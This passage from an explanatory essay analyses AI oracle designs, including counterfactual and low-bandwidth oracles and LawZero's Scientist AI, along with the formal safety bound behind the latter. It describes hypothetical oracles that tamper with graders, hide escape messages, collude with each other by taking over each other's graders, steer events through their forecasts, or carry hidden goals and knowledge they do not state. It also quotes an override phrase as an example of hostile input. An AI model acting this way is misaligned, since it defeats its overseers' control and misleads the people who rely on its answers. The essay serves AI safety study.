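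If the oracle could influence the device, the scoring rule would determine whether it gained by causing erasures or by preventing them. With a score of 1 minus the squared error, a good forecaster's expected score is 0.79 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, so it would gain by causing erasures. With a score of minus the squared error, its expected score is −0.21 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, so it would gain by preventing them. Either way, the answers people read would no longer be a random sample.

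Finally, the erasure itself must not change the outcome. Suppose a doctor asks how likely a patient is to die tonight. If the oracle's answer is erased, hospital rules require a specialist, and 10 percent of such patients die. On the ordinary ward, 40 percent die. The oracle is trained only on cases where its answer was erased, so it learns to answer 10 percent. The doctor reads this and leaves the patient on the ward, where the risk is 40 percent. The oracle had no incentive to mislead anybody, and its forecast was correct for the cases it was trained on. To avoid this problem, the hospital would have to treat patients after an erasure as if nobody had asked, which may be unacceptable when it means leaving them on the ward.

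The automatic grader has to be secure too. In the comments on Dai's post, Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objects that a physical machine computes the score, so a capable oracle could tamper with it. Dai replies that the machine can be very simple, since it only has to keep the answer in protected storage and measure the answer's distance from an outcome that someone recorded independently. This makes tampering harder, but according to a later comment, training would still have to produce a system that ignores any way of changing the recorded outcome, even one that would work.

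### One question at a time

The reward must cover only a single episode, because otherwise the oracle could gain from what happens after people read its answer. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's forum post about the two designs, imagines an oracle that answers every question with the same escape message, which somebody eventually reads. Armstrong replies that the oracle earns no reward for this, since the episode ends before anyone reads the answer.

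If the oracle also counted later rewards, the design would fail badly. At the bank, the oracle earns an average of 0.0079 per question for honest forecasts, but if it escaped, it might secure a reward of 1 on every later question. If erasures were rarer, honesty would be worth even less by comparison. The commenter suspects that the design assumes the AI will "play nice", and Armstrong answers that designers write the reward and can train the oracle in separate episodes. This lets designers decide what the reward measures, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained system will pursue only that. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, some learners acted to benefit later steps although the researchers had set them to count only the immediate reward.

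The scheme also requires that people not ask again after an erasure. Suppose an answer is erased and the bank puts the same question to a second oracle, whose answer it will read 99 percent of the time. The first oracle is rewarded only when its own answer is erased, and depositors will then probably read the second oracle's forecast, so the first oracle predicts the effect of that forecast. If the bank keeps asking until it gets an answer, each oracle in the chain predicts the effect of its successors' forecasts. A run forecast of 97 percent can then be self-consistent again, and it scores better than a forecast of 30 percent.

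One commenter suggests the oracle could instead assume that every future answer will also be erased. Armstrong doubts this would help, because at a 1 percent erasure rate, ten erasures in a row have a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and the oracle would be predicting a world full of frustrated users. He would rather make erasures less frequent and forbid repeat questions.

### Several oracles

Two companies that never communicate can create the same problem if each builds a counterfactual oracle. A commenter on Dai's post points out that the oracles learn from worlds that contain each other's answers unless both oracles' answers are erased at the same time.

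Suppose two oracles forecast bank runs, each with an independent 1 percent chance of having its answer erased, and depositors panic if either publishes a forecast of 50 percent or more. If the second oracle always forecasts 97 percent, the chance of a run when the first oracle's answer is erased is 0.99 × 97% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 96 percent. The first oracle therefore does best by forecasting 96 percent, which makes a high forecast best for the second oracle too. Each expects a score of about 0.96, compared with 0.79 if both forecast 30 percent. Two forecasts of 30 percent would also reinforce each other, so the oracles won't necessarily cause a run. But a company that selected oracles by their scores would favour the pair that does.

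More capable oracles could cooperate on purpose. Each could hide in its answer the design of a program that takes over the other's grader and gives the other oracle the maximum score. When one oracle's answer is erased, people still read the other's 99 percent of the time, so both could benefit from the exchange. Using a single random number to decide when to erase all the oracles' answers together would remove both problems, as long as nobody had already acted on an earlier answer. But competitors would have to agree to use it, and a day without any forecasts might itself alarm depositors.

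A commenter on *Oracle paper* raises a harder case, in which the oracles neither communicate nor influence one another. An oracle about to write a dangerous message might reason that similar oracles have probably written the same message before, and that one of them may already be free and able to release this one before the shutdown. Its choice does not cause the earlier messages but is evidence of them, so an oracle that considers only what its answer causes would ignore this reasoning. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, think it would be extremely difficult to control which way a trained predictor reasons.

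Hubinger and colleagues also point out that shared erasures do not stop another AI from predicting what the oracle would have answered and telling people, so the answer can influence the world even though nobody reads it. They therefore think that designers would probably have to make the oracle predict a world without any powerful AI, which differs from the real world much more than one in which a single answer is missing.

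### Asking a predictor to assume an erasure

Hubinger and colleagues consider a version for language models that already predict text well. People commit in advance to ignoring the model's output if a random number generator, ideally a quantum one, produces a certain number. They then ask the model to predict what happens given that the generator produced that number. Without that commitment, it would be strange for people to ignore a powerful predictor, and the model might infer that a deceptive AI had taken over.

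The commitment helps, but the model's input can only include what people observed, and they can't distinguish a rigged generator from a fair one that produced the number by chance. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a hostile AI having rigged the generator to produce the number every time. If a fair generator produces the number 1 percent of the time, observing it raises the probability of rigging to about 1 percent. If a fair generator produces it once in a million times, the probability rises to 99 percent, and the model then predicts what a hostile AI would want people to see. Armstrong's preference for rarer erasures would therefore make this version more dangerous.

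Hudson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that an oracle could learn to predict either the real world or the world as it would be without its prediction. Training on old text cannot separate the two, because the oracle's predictions had no effect on that text. A real erasure helps separate them by penalising an oracle that forecasts a 97 percent chance of a run because it expects people to read the forecast. But it would not penalise an oracle that could detect erasures and changed its forecasts accordingly.

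One could also ask a model only about the past, which no answer can change. Hubinger and colleagues see promise in this if the model can reason about pasts that differ from the real one, but they warn that it may treat its own existence as a fact and bias every prediction toward worlds in which it exists. Overall, they are pessimistic about getting a model to ignore the effects of its answers by specifying that nobody reads them.

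### A list of safe answers

People always read the low-bandwidth oracle's answers, so its safety depends on which answers are on the list. If the message that would get the oracle released isn't listed, the oracle can only choose the most rewarding listed answer. This argument holds however intelligent the oracle is, but people have to judge every listed answer correctly. That is easy for "yes" and "no". For more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones.

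A choice among 16 answers carries 4 bits of information (2⁴ = 16). A hundred such choices carry 400 bits, enough to spell out 80 letters at 5 bits each. The number of possible sequences quickly becomes too large for anyone to check. At one minute each, reviewing every pair of answers would take about four hours, and reviewing every sequence of five would take two years without a break. The list also doesn't restrict when the oracle replies. If the oracle could also choose which of 16 seconds to answer in, each reply would carry 8 bits.

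These figures are upper limits on what a series of answers could convey. An oracle rewarded for a single answer has no reason to use that answer as one letter of a longer message. The danger arises when rewards depend on several answers. Suppose people trust messages of up to 5 bits but want to choose among 1,024 options, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If nobody can grade the first half until the second arrives, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would gain from the release that follows.

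Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to settle each oracle's reward before running the next one. A hundred questions about next week's share prices would then take nearly two years, and a hundred about next year's profits would take a century.

An oracle limited to a short list can still steer events through the answer it chooses. Suppose it earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and depositors treat "run" as an alarming forecast. "Run" is then correct 97 percent of the time and "no run" 70 percent, so the oracle answers "run". The same reward leads to a worse result for the dam. If the oracle answers "fails", engineers come and the dam fails only 10 percent of the time. If it answers "holds", nobody comes and the dam holds 20 percent of the time. The oracle maximises its reward by answering "holds", which leaves the dam with an 80 percent chance of failing.

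Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether the oracle speaks or stays silent. Neither the bank nor the dam example qualifies. To check this condition, designers must know how people would react to each answer, and they may need an oracle to find that out.

### Which questions suit each design

The counterfactual oracle needs an outcome that a machine can record without anyone reading the answer. If the question is whether a treatment works, somebody must test the treatment after the answer is erased. The low-bandwidth oracle can work with vaguer goals, because people can read its answer, act on it and then judge the result. For example, if the oracle is choosing among research projects, people could fund the project it selects and another picked at random. They would then reward the oracle according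 to how much better its choice turned out.

| Question | Counterfactual oracle | Low-bandwidth oracle |
|---|---|---|
| How much rain will fall next month? | Useful, since forecasts don't affect rain | Useful if the list contains suitable ranges |
| Will the dam fail if nobody acts? | Useful as a warning | May give false reassurance |
| How likely is a bank run after we publish your forecast? | Gives the chance without publication | May cause the run |
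| Which of 16 research projects should we fund? | Useful only if somebody also tests the projects after an erasure | Useful if people can compare the results |
| What would a new drug for this disease look like? | Rarely useful, because somebody must make and test a design nobody has read | Can only choose among designs people already have |

Designers could also combine the two methods by letting a counterfactual oracle choose among 16 probability ranges. A leaked answer could then carry at most 4 bits of information, and the oracle would correctly choose a high range for the dam. But it would still predict what would happen if nobody read its answer, so it could give the doctor the same false reassurance about the patient on the ward.

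## Training a predictor that has no stake in its answers

Armstrong and O'Rorke try to contain an oracle's motive, whereas Bengio and colleagues (2026) try to train a system that never acquires one. They develop this design, called Scientist AI, at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025.

Companies first train today's language models to imitate human writing, which people produced in pursuit of their own goals. The models then learn by trial and error, partly from rewards for answers that human raters approve of. Bengio hypothesizes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that both stages give models goals nobody specified, including self-preservation. Self-preservation is a common theme in human writing and a useful step toward almost any other goal.

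LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the ways a system can act on the world. Any oracle has few affordances. Scientist AI is an attempt to limit goal-directedness too, without limiting intelligence.

### Separating claims from facts

Each item in the training data is either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, a program's output, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said or wrote something, with the place and date. Ordinary text is treated as a communication act by default. Lu and Bengio give the example of a company that states its product is safe. The data set records that the company said so on a certain date, which leaves open whether the product is safe.

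Suppose the clinic's drug is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and two sources say it is safe. The manufacturer would say this 95 percent of the time if the drug were safe and 90 percent of the time if it weren't, so its statement raises the probability of safety only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or 51 percent. An independent hospital would say it 90 percent of the time if the drug were safe and 20 percent of the time if it weren't, so its statement alone would raise the probability to 82 percent. A model that tries to explain these statements has to account for why each source made them, whereas a model that only imitates text learns just that people say the drug is safe.

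Nobody in this example directly observes that the drug is safe, so the system must also practise judging facts it never sees. A second network, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that might account for a record, and the predictor gives each one a probability. Whenever a record contains a claim, one of the proposed facts must be that the claim is true. The predictor therefore learns to assess factual statements even on subjects where the data consist only of what people have said.

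The predictor has to interpret "the drug is safe" as a statement about the drug, not about what people generally say. Bengio and colleagues expect this because one fact can explain laboratory measurements and statements by many people in many languages more compactly than treating each statement separately. This is plausible for drugs that researchers have tested. It is less convincing when nearly everyone repeats the same mistake and nobody has measured anything, because "X is true" and "people believe X" then explain the records about equally well. The paper treats this as an assumption to test, for example by asking both whether X is true and whether people claim X, or by checking that paraphrases and translations get the same answer.

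The format exists only as a list of requirements, since Bengio and colleagues have not completed a program that converts ordinary text into it. They also say that a developer would have to train the predictor from scratch, because existing language models have already learned from raw text. They suggest, however, that experiments on converted language models could provide some early evidence.

### The posterior as the target

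The predictor is trained to give the posterior probability of each statement, given the prior and the data set. Bengio and colleagues require a training loss that is zero if the predictor matches the posterior on every question and positive otherwise. They call a predictor "honest" if it is faithful to that posterior. An honest predictor can be wrong if the data are misleading, but its answers do not depend on the effect they would have on readers.

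No real predictor will match the posterior exactly, so the paper also considers unjustified confidence. With a margin of 10 percent, a failure is a question to which the predictor gives a probability below 5 percent when the posterior is above 10 percent, or above 95 percent when the posterior is below 90 percent. With enough computation, the share of such questions falls to zero. However, the proof assumes most of this result, because it assumes that the predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask. The result also covers only the share of questions, so a predictor that fails on one in a million may still fail on an important one.

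### What the invariance rules out

Consequence-invariant training forbids any signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of what its released answers cause. The training run uses a fixed data set, and developers may choose among saved versions of the network only by measures computed from that data set. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of an answer, as with the bank run, because forecasting an effect is different from being rewarded for it.

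Developers can build this separation by splitting the loss in two. The first part trains the system to explain past data. The second trains it to apply those explanations to questions about the future, and developers block training updates from the second part from changing the explanations. The system then cannot learn to favour an explanation because of the future that explanation leads to.

The formal definition uses symmetry under rearrangements of the possible futures. A rearrangement leaves the past unchanged and swaps only futures that are equally likely under the prior. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its rearranged counterpart alike. A reward for bringing about one outcome would break the symmetry, because a rearrangement could swap that outcome for an equally likely one that earns no reward. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior has this symmetry,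 but leave the exact relation between the symmetry and the plain-language rule to future work.

Their main example is the number that moves up or down by one at each step with the published probability, so that every forecast between 25 and 75 percent is correct. The relevant rearrangement is a mirror that exchanges up and down. A predictor that respects it must satisfy

P(up | position z) = 1 − P(up | position −z).

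| What the forecasts do | Forecast of "up" at +50 | Forecast of "up" at −50 | Does it satisfy the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Push the number toward 100 | 75% | 75% | No |
| Push it toward 0 | 25% | 75% | Yes |
| Push it away from 0 | 75% | 25% | Yes |

The invariance therefore rules out steering toward 100 from both sides but, as the paper acknowledges, not steering toward 0, which is its own mirror image. The last row is more worrying. From 0, the first step is a coin flip, but after that the forecasts push the number outward, and it reaches 100 or −100 after about 200 steps on average, compared with 10,000 under a constant forecast of 50 percent. If the harm event were an extreme move in either direction, such as a boom or a crash, a perfectly invariant predictor could still make it happen about fifty times sooner.

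More symmetry gives more protection. In a second example, the positions form a circle, and a random offset after release makes every starting point equally likely. An invariant predictor cannot distinguish the positions, so it cannot steer toward any particular one.

Real harms may have few useful counterparts. A bank run with a 30 percent chance can be swapped only with another event that has a 30 percent chance, which rules out "no run" because its chance is 70 percent. The condition constrains the predictor only if the system's language can describe that other event. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat and do not analyse it.

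The condition also applies to the training process, and a trained predictor may violate it. A network with random settings almost certainly makes lopsided errors, and some may remain after training. So consequence-invariance removes one reason for training to favour a predictor that steers, but it does not rule out that the finished predictor steers by accident. The safety theorem is about this accidental steering.

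### A bound on dangerous predictors

Theorem 5.26 gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if, even with the rejection rule in place, its answers add more risk over a whole deployment than the designers allow.

Before training, the network has random settings. Sort all the predictors that these settings could produce into narrow groups by training loss. Within a group, the predictors disagree with the posterior by about the same amount in total, though not on the same questions. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. Let C be the most that training can multiply that share within a group. Then at every step of training,

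P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

For the proof, add up the probability over all the groups:

P(dangerous) = sum of P(dangerous | group) × P(group) ≤ sum of C × R × P(group) = C × R.

The inequality follows from the definitions of C and R. The last step holds because the probabilities of the groups sum to 1. The proof also assumes that training never reaches a predictor that was impossible at the start.

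Predictors must be grouped by loss because training is extremely selective. A predictor that guesses at random gets all 1,000 yes-or-no questions right with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, yet training can produce one that does. If C included that improvement, it would be enormous. C compares only predictors with the same loss, so it measures whether training favours the dangerous ones within each group.

Suppose R is 10⁻¹².

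| Most that training multiplies the share (C) | Bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹² |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁹ | 0.001 |
| 10¹² | 1, so the theorem gives no protection |

The bound applies to one training step chosen in advance. If developers save 1,000 versions and keep the one with the lowest loss, they might keep a dangerous one, so the bound could be up to 1,000 times higher. The bound in the second row would then rise from one in a billion to one in a million.

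Using the worst group for R can also make the theorem useless when the real danger is low. Suppose the dangerous share is 10⁻¹² in every group but one, where it is 1 percent. With C at 1,000, C × R is 10, which sets no limit. But if training ends in that group only once in a million runs, weighting each group by its probability gives a bound of about 10⁻⁵. Appendix B of the paper calculates the bound this way.

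The theorem is meant for the imperfect predictors produced during training. With unlimited computation, designers would not need it, because the predictor would match the posterior and would be safe if the posterior was.

Bengio and colleagues say that the theorem is only algebra once the limit C is granted, and that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. Tests could show that R is large but could hardly show that it is tiny. Finding no dangerous predictors among 1,000 drawn at random from a group would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the dangerous share was below about 0.3 percent. Showing in the same way that it was below 10⁻¹² would take about three trillion predictors. Networks with random settings are also almost never accurate, so even drawing from the groups that matter would require special sampling methods. The paper suggests borrowing some from statistical physics.

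### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

The argument that R is small rests on the kind of harm the paper considers, which requires many misleading answers or a few enormous errors. An example is persuading a series of operators to switch off monitoring. A predictor that makes scattered mistakes is unlikely to cause such harm, much as random keystrokes are unlikely to produce a working program. The argument that C is small is that training never rewards an answer for its consequences, so it has no signal that favors predictors that would cause such harm.

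Appendix B makes this argument geometrically. It treats each question as a separate dimension and a predictor's errors as a vector with one component per question. Predictors with equal loss have error vectors of roughly equal length, so the vectors' endpoints lie roughly on a sphere. A dangerous predictor must have an unusually large part of its vector in the few dimensions that matter for the harm, and very few vectors in a high-dimensional space do.

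The resulting bound for each group is

dangerous share after training ≤ exp(K₁ + K₂ + ln N − d × Ψ), where

- d is the number of dimensions in the group, which is close to the number of questions, and Ψ measures how much rarity each dimension contributes;
- N is the number of different patterns of error that would each cause the harm;
- K₂ measures how far the random starting settings favour those patterns;
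- K₁ measures how far the features that training responds to, such as the slope of the loss, happen to pick out dangerous predictors.

Suppose 100 out of a million questions matter. If the arrows representing predictors' errors are equally likely to point in any direction, these 100 questions account for an average of one ten-thousandth of a predictor's squared error. Suppose also that a predictor can be dangerous only if these questions account for at least ten times that share. A standard calculation then puts the chance of a dangerous predictor below 10⁻¹⁴⁵. If 10³⁰ different patterns of error would each cause the harm, this upper bound rises to 10⁻¹¹⁵.

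Bengio and colleagues expect K₁ to grow with the number of errors that matter, so suppose it is 100. Training then multiplies the dangerous share by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, and the final bound is 10⁻⁷². The argument depends heavily on R, because they expect C to be larger than 1,000 but R to be so small that even an enormous C doesn't matter.

The appendix's formula for this evenly spread case gives too low a probability because it reverses the two arguments of a relative entropy. With two important questions among 1,000, it puts the chance of ten times the average share at no more than about 7 in 10 million, but the exact chance is about 4 in 100,000. The calculation above uses the correct order. The error does not affect the general bound, which assumes that some positive Ψ exists.

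The argument depends mostly on that assumption. Real networks need not spread their errors evenly, and according to the appendix, predictors that meet the condition may not be rare if the errors that matter barely change the loss. If typical predictors in the example already had a thousandth of their squared error on the 100 important questions, which is ten times the even share, about half of all predictors in the group would meet the condition.

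### One cause for ten thousand errors

The paper illustrates the rarity of dangerous predictors with a mental-health chatbot. Scientist AI serves as the guardrail and judges whether each of the chatbot's replies is safe to send. The harm event is severe psychological damage to 100 initially healthy users. To allow it, the guardrail must wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each user, which makes 10,000 errors. If 1 percent of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

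0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues note that the 1 percent is only illustrative. They also note that the theorem does not assume independence, since R is the actual share of dangerous predictors, regardless of how their errors arise. But the number is so small because of independence. A neural network uses the same weights to answer every question, so a single fault can affect thousands of answers.

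Suppose one predictor in a million has a fault that makes it approve all 10,000 replies. The dangerous share is then at least 10⁻⁶, which is 10¹⁹⁹⁹⁴ times the figure in the illustration. If training multiplies that share by 1,000, the bound is no better than one in a thousand, and if training multiplies it by a million, the theorem gives no protection. Studying the errors one at a time would not reveal the problem, because the fault raises each error's rate only from 1 percent to about 1.0001 percent.

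The fault also does not need to cause an error every time. If it made each error 95 percent likely, the guardrail would almost never make all 10,000 errors but would almost always make at least 9,000, which may be enough to harm the users. In the terms of Appendix B, the errors then count as roughly one independent error instead of 10,000, so they are unlikely only if the fault itself is unlikely.

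The best-known candidate for such a fault is a learned inner goal. Training might happen to produce a network that pursues an aim of its own and gives misleading answers wherever they serve that aim. Bengio and colleagues reply that the errors must form a coordinated pattern, whatever their source. They argue that such patterns are rare among predictors with the same loss, and that the loss penalises each deviation from the posterior.

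The first part of this reply relies on the point in dispute, because a pattern can be rare among independent errors and still be common among networks that have a goal. The penalty may also be very small. Suppose 100 million questions about harm carry a tenth of the training weight, and the network gets 10,000 of them badly wrong, adding 5 nats of loss on each. The average loss rises by 0.1 × 10,000 ÷ 100,000,000 × 5, or 0.00005 nats, which a developer would struggle to notice.

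How often a network would have such a goal is still an open question. Training without rewards for outcomes does less to encourage one than today's methods do. This is an advantage of the design, but the comparison does not give a value for R.

A predictor can systematically misread "harm" without having any goal. Suppose most of the training text uses the word for physical injury, and the network learns to ignore psychological damage. It would then approve all of the chatbot's critical replies. Bengio and colleagues answer that drift in meaning is dangerous only if it coincides with the harm event. They add that a misreading should conflict with paraphrases and related statements elsewhere in the data, and that a predictor unsure of a word's meaning should output a higher risk estimate.

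These checks would help with a word that has many clear synonyms, but they would help less if the related statements shared the same narrow meaning. Training could then favour the misreading because it fits the text well, without rewarding the predictor for the consequences of its answers. C could be large even though the developers had followed every rule.

The form of the rejection rule suggests another common cause. The rule compares the estimated risk of releasing an answer with the estimated risk of silence. If a predictor has not learned that its answers affect anything, it gives the same estimate for both, so the estimated increase in risk is always zero and the rule withholds nothing. A network that gives 50 percent to everything therefore passes every answer, including the 50 percent forecast that would set off the run at the bank. Appendix B suggests that starting the network with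 predictions near 50 percent makes dangerous predictors rarer, because a dangerous predictor must estimate harm as unlikely. That would be true if the rule rejected answers above a fixed limit, but this rule has no such limit.

As a partial remedy, the design requires training to give substantial weight to the questions the guardrail uses, including questions about the effect of releasing an answer. A predictor that ignores such effects would then have a higher loss. How well this works depends on whether the training data contain enough examples of people reacting to answers like the ones the system will give.

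The predictor might also give too much weight to an explanation of the data that involves a hidden strategic adversary. The paper argues that such an explanation would be visible in the Explainer's output and would raise the estimated risk, since it predicts that the adversary will do harm. This works for a hypothesis that describes the adversary's plans correctly, but not for the deceptive hypotheses of the malign-prior argument, whose predictions about harm are false.

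### Knowledge the system cannot put into words

An honest answer is less reassuring if the network has information that its answers leave out. Paul Christiano and colleagues described this problem in 2021 as eliciting latent knowledge. For example, a network might detect from a patient's scans that a drug is failing, but answer "Is the drug working?" with only what a doctor would conclude from the same scans.

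The Explainer is meant to make such gaps costly. Suppose the question is whether the drug will harm a patient, and the Explainer proposes weak kidneys as a relevant fact. The predictor puts weak kidneys at 30 percent, harm given weak kidneys at 40 percent, and harm otherwise at 1 percent. Its answer should therefore be

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 1% = 12.7%.

To report 2 percent instead, the predictor would have to change at least one of the other figures. It could claim that the probability of weak kidneys is below 3 percent, but the patient's blood tests might contradict that. Training penalises such inconsistencies, so a false answer requires further false answers to support it. People can also audit each step, because it is a sentence with a probability attached.

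This works only for knowledge that sentences can express. If the network recognises a danger through a pattern in the scans that no statement describes, the Explainer cannot propose that pattern, and the explanation can be consistent without it. Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved the problem, but argue that their theorem does not require a full solution, because any hidden process that caused serious harm would still have to produce the coordinated errors that R and C are supposed to limit. However, if those errors can have a common cause, a hidden process is a plausible one, and this defence is no stronger than the argument that R is small.

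The definition of unjustified confidence also does not rule out hidden knowledge. A predictor that reports 50 percent counts as cautious even if its internal calculations already determine the answer.

### What the argument excludes

Several kinds of harm fall outside the guarantee by the authors' own account.

| Exclusion | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Honest, uncoordinated mistakes | The data cover too few patients, so the answer understates the risk |
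| Deliberate misuse | A poisoner uses a correct answer |
| A posterior that misses the hazard | No record bears on what the drug does to the heart after ten years |
| Hostile inputs | Someone words a question to deceive the system, or chooses the data to steer its answers |
| Several predictors that interact | Two hospitals' predictors influence the same patients |
| Beliefs without words | The network detects a danger that it cannot state |
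| Agents built on the predictor | A program orders drugs on the basis of the answers |

The first exclusion does not cover every honest mistake. Misreading "harm" can be an honest mistake, but it affects thousands of answers in a coordinated way. If it makes the harm event likely enough, the predictor is dangerous in the theorem's sense, and R has to include it.

The third exclusion affects the meaning of the whole result. The posterior is both the training target and the standard for judging danger, so a hazard that leaves no sign in the data is missing from both. More computation would bring the predictor closer to the posterior but would not reveal such a hazard.

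The data format gives some defence against hostile inputs. If a document contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the system records that someone wrote them and has no reason to obey. A false claim planted in the data is likewise only evidence that someone made it. An attacker would do better to target the program that converts text into records. If that program records a lie as a measurement, the predictor learns to match it.

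### Criticism and progress by late 2026

An online critic of an earlier version of the proposal objected that a system will predict badly if it assumes its words have no effect, because people ask for predictions in order to act on them, and because the system's own chips, electricity and staff are part of the world it describes. The 2026 design addresses the effect on people's actions by treating each released answer as an intervention whose effects the predictor must forecast. The system's presence in the world it describes is still a problem, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a world containing the predictor is difficult to model.

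LawZero (2026) announced the result more confidently than the paper presents it, concluding that honesty makes deception "extremely unlikely" and that there is therefore no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The theorem supports this only if R and C are small, which the paper supports with informal arguments rather than measurements. LawZero also states in the announcement that the result rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee, and describes experiments that would test those assumptions.

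The paper reports no trained predictor. It lists as future work testing the data format and the assumptions about meaning, and finding limits on R for specific threats. One experiment would compare predictors with similar losses and check whether anything training responds to, such as the slope of the loss, identifies the ones that behave dangerously in a test. If the experiment found such a signal, C could be large. Not finding one would be weaker evidence, because the experiment could have missed it.

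LawZero has since obtained much more funding and computing power. In July 2026, it announced a donation of computing power from the chip maker NVIDIA, which it described as essential to training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale (LawZero, 2026). In September, the governments of Canada and Germany awarded it 300 million Canadian dollars, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will pay for more researchers and computing, and that LawZero will open an office in Berlin.

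The first working products had not yet appeared in November 2026. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional account, says a demonstration is planned for 2027. The first product will be a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's action could cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. A successful demonstration would show that the predictor can recognise harmful actions. It would provide much less evidence about R, because a predictor with a rare common fault could also pass.
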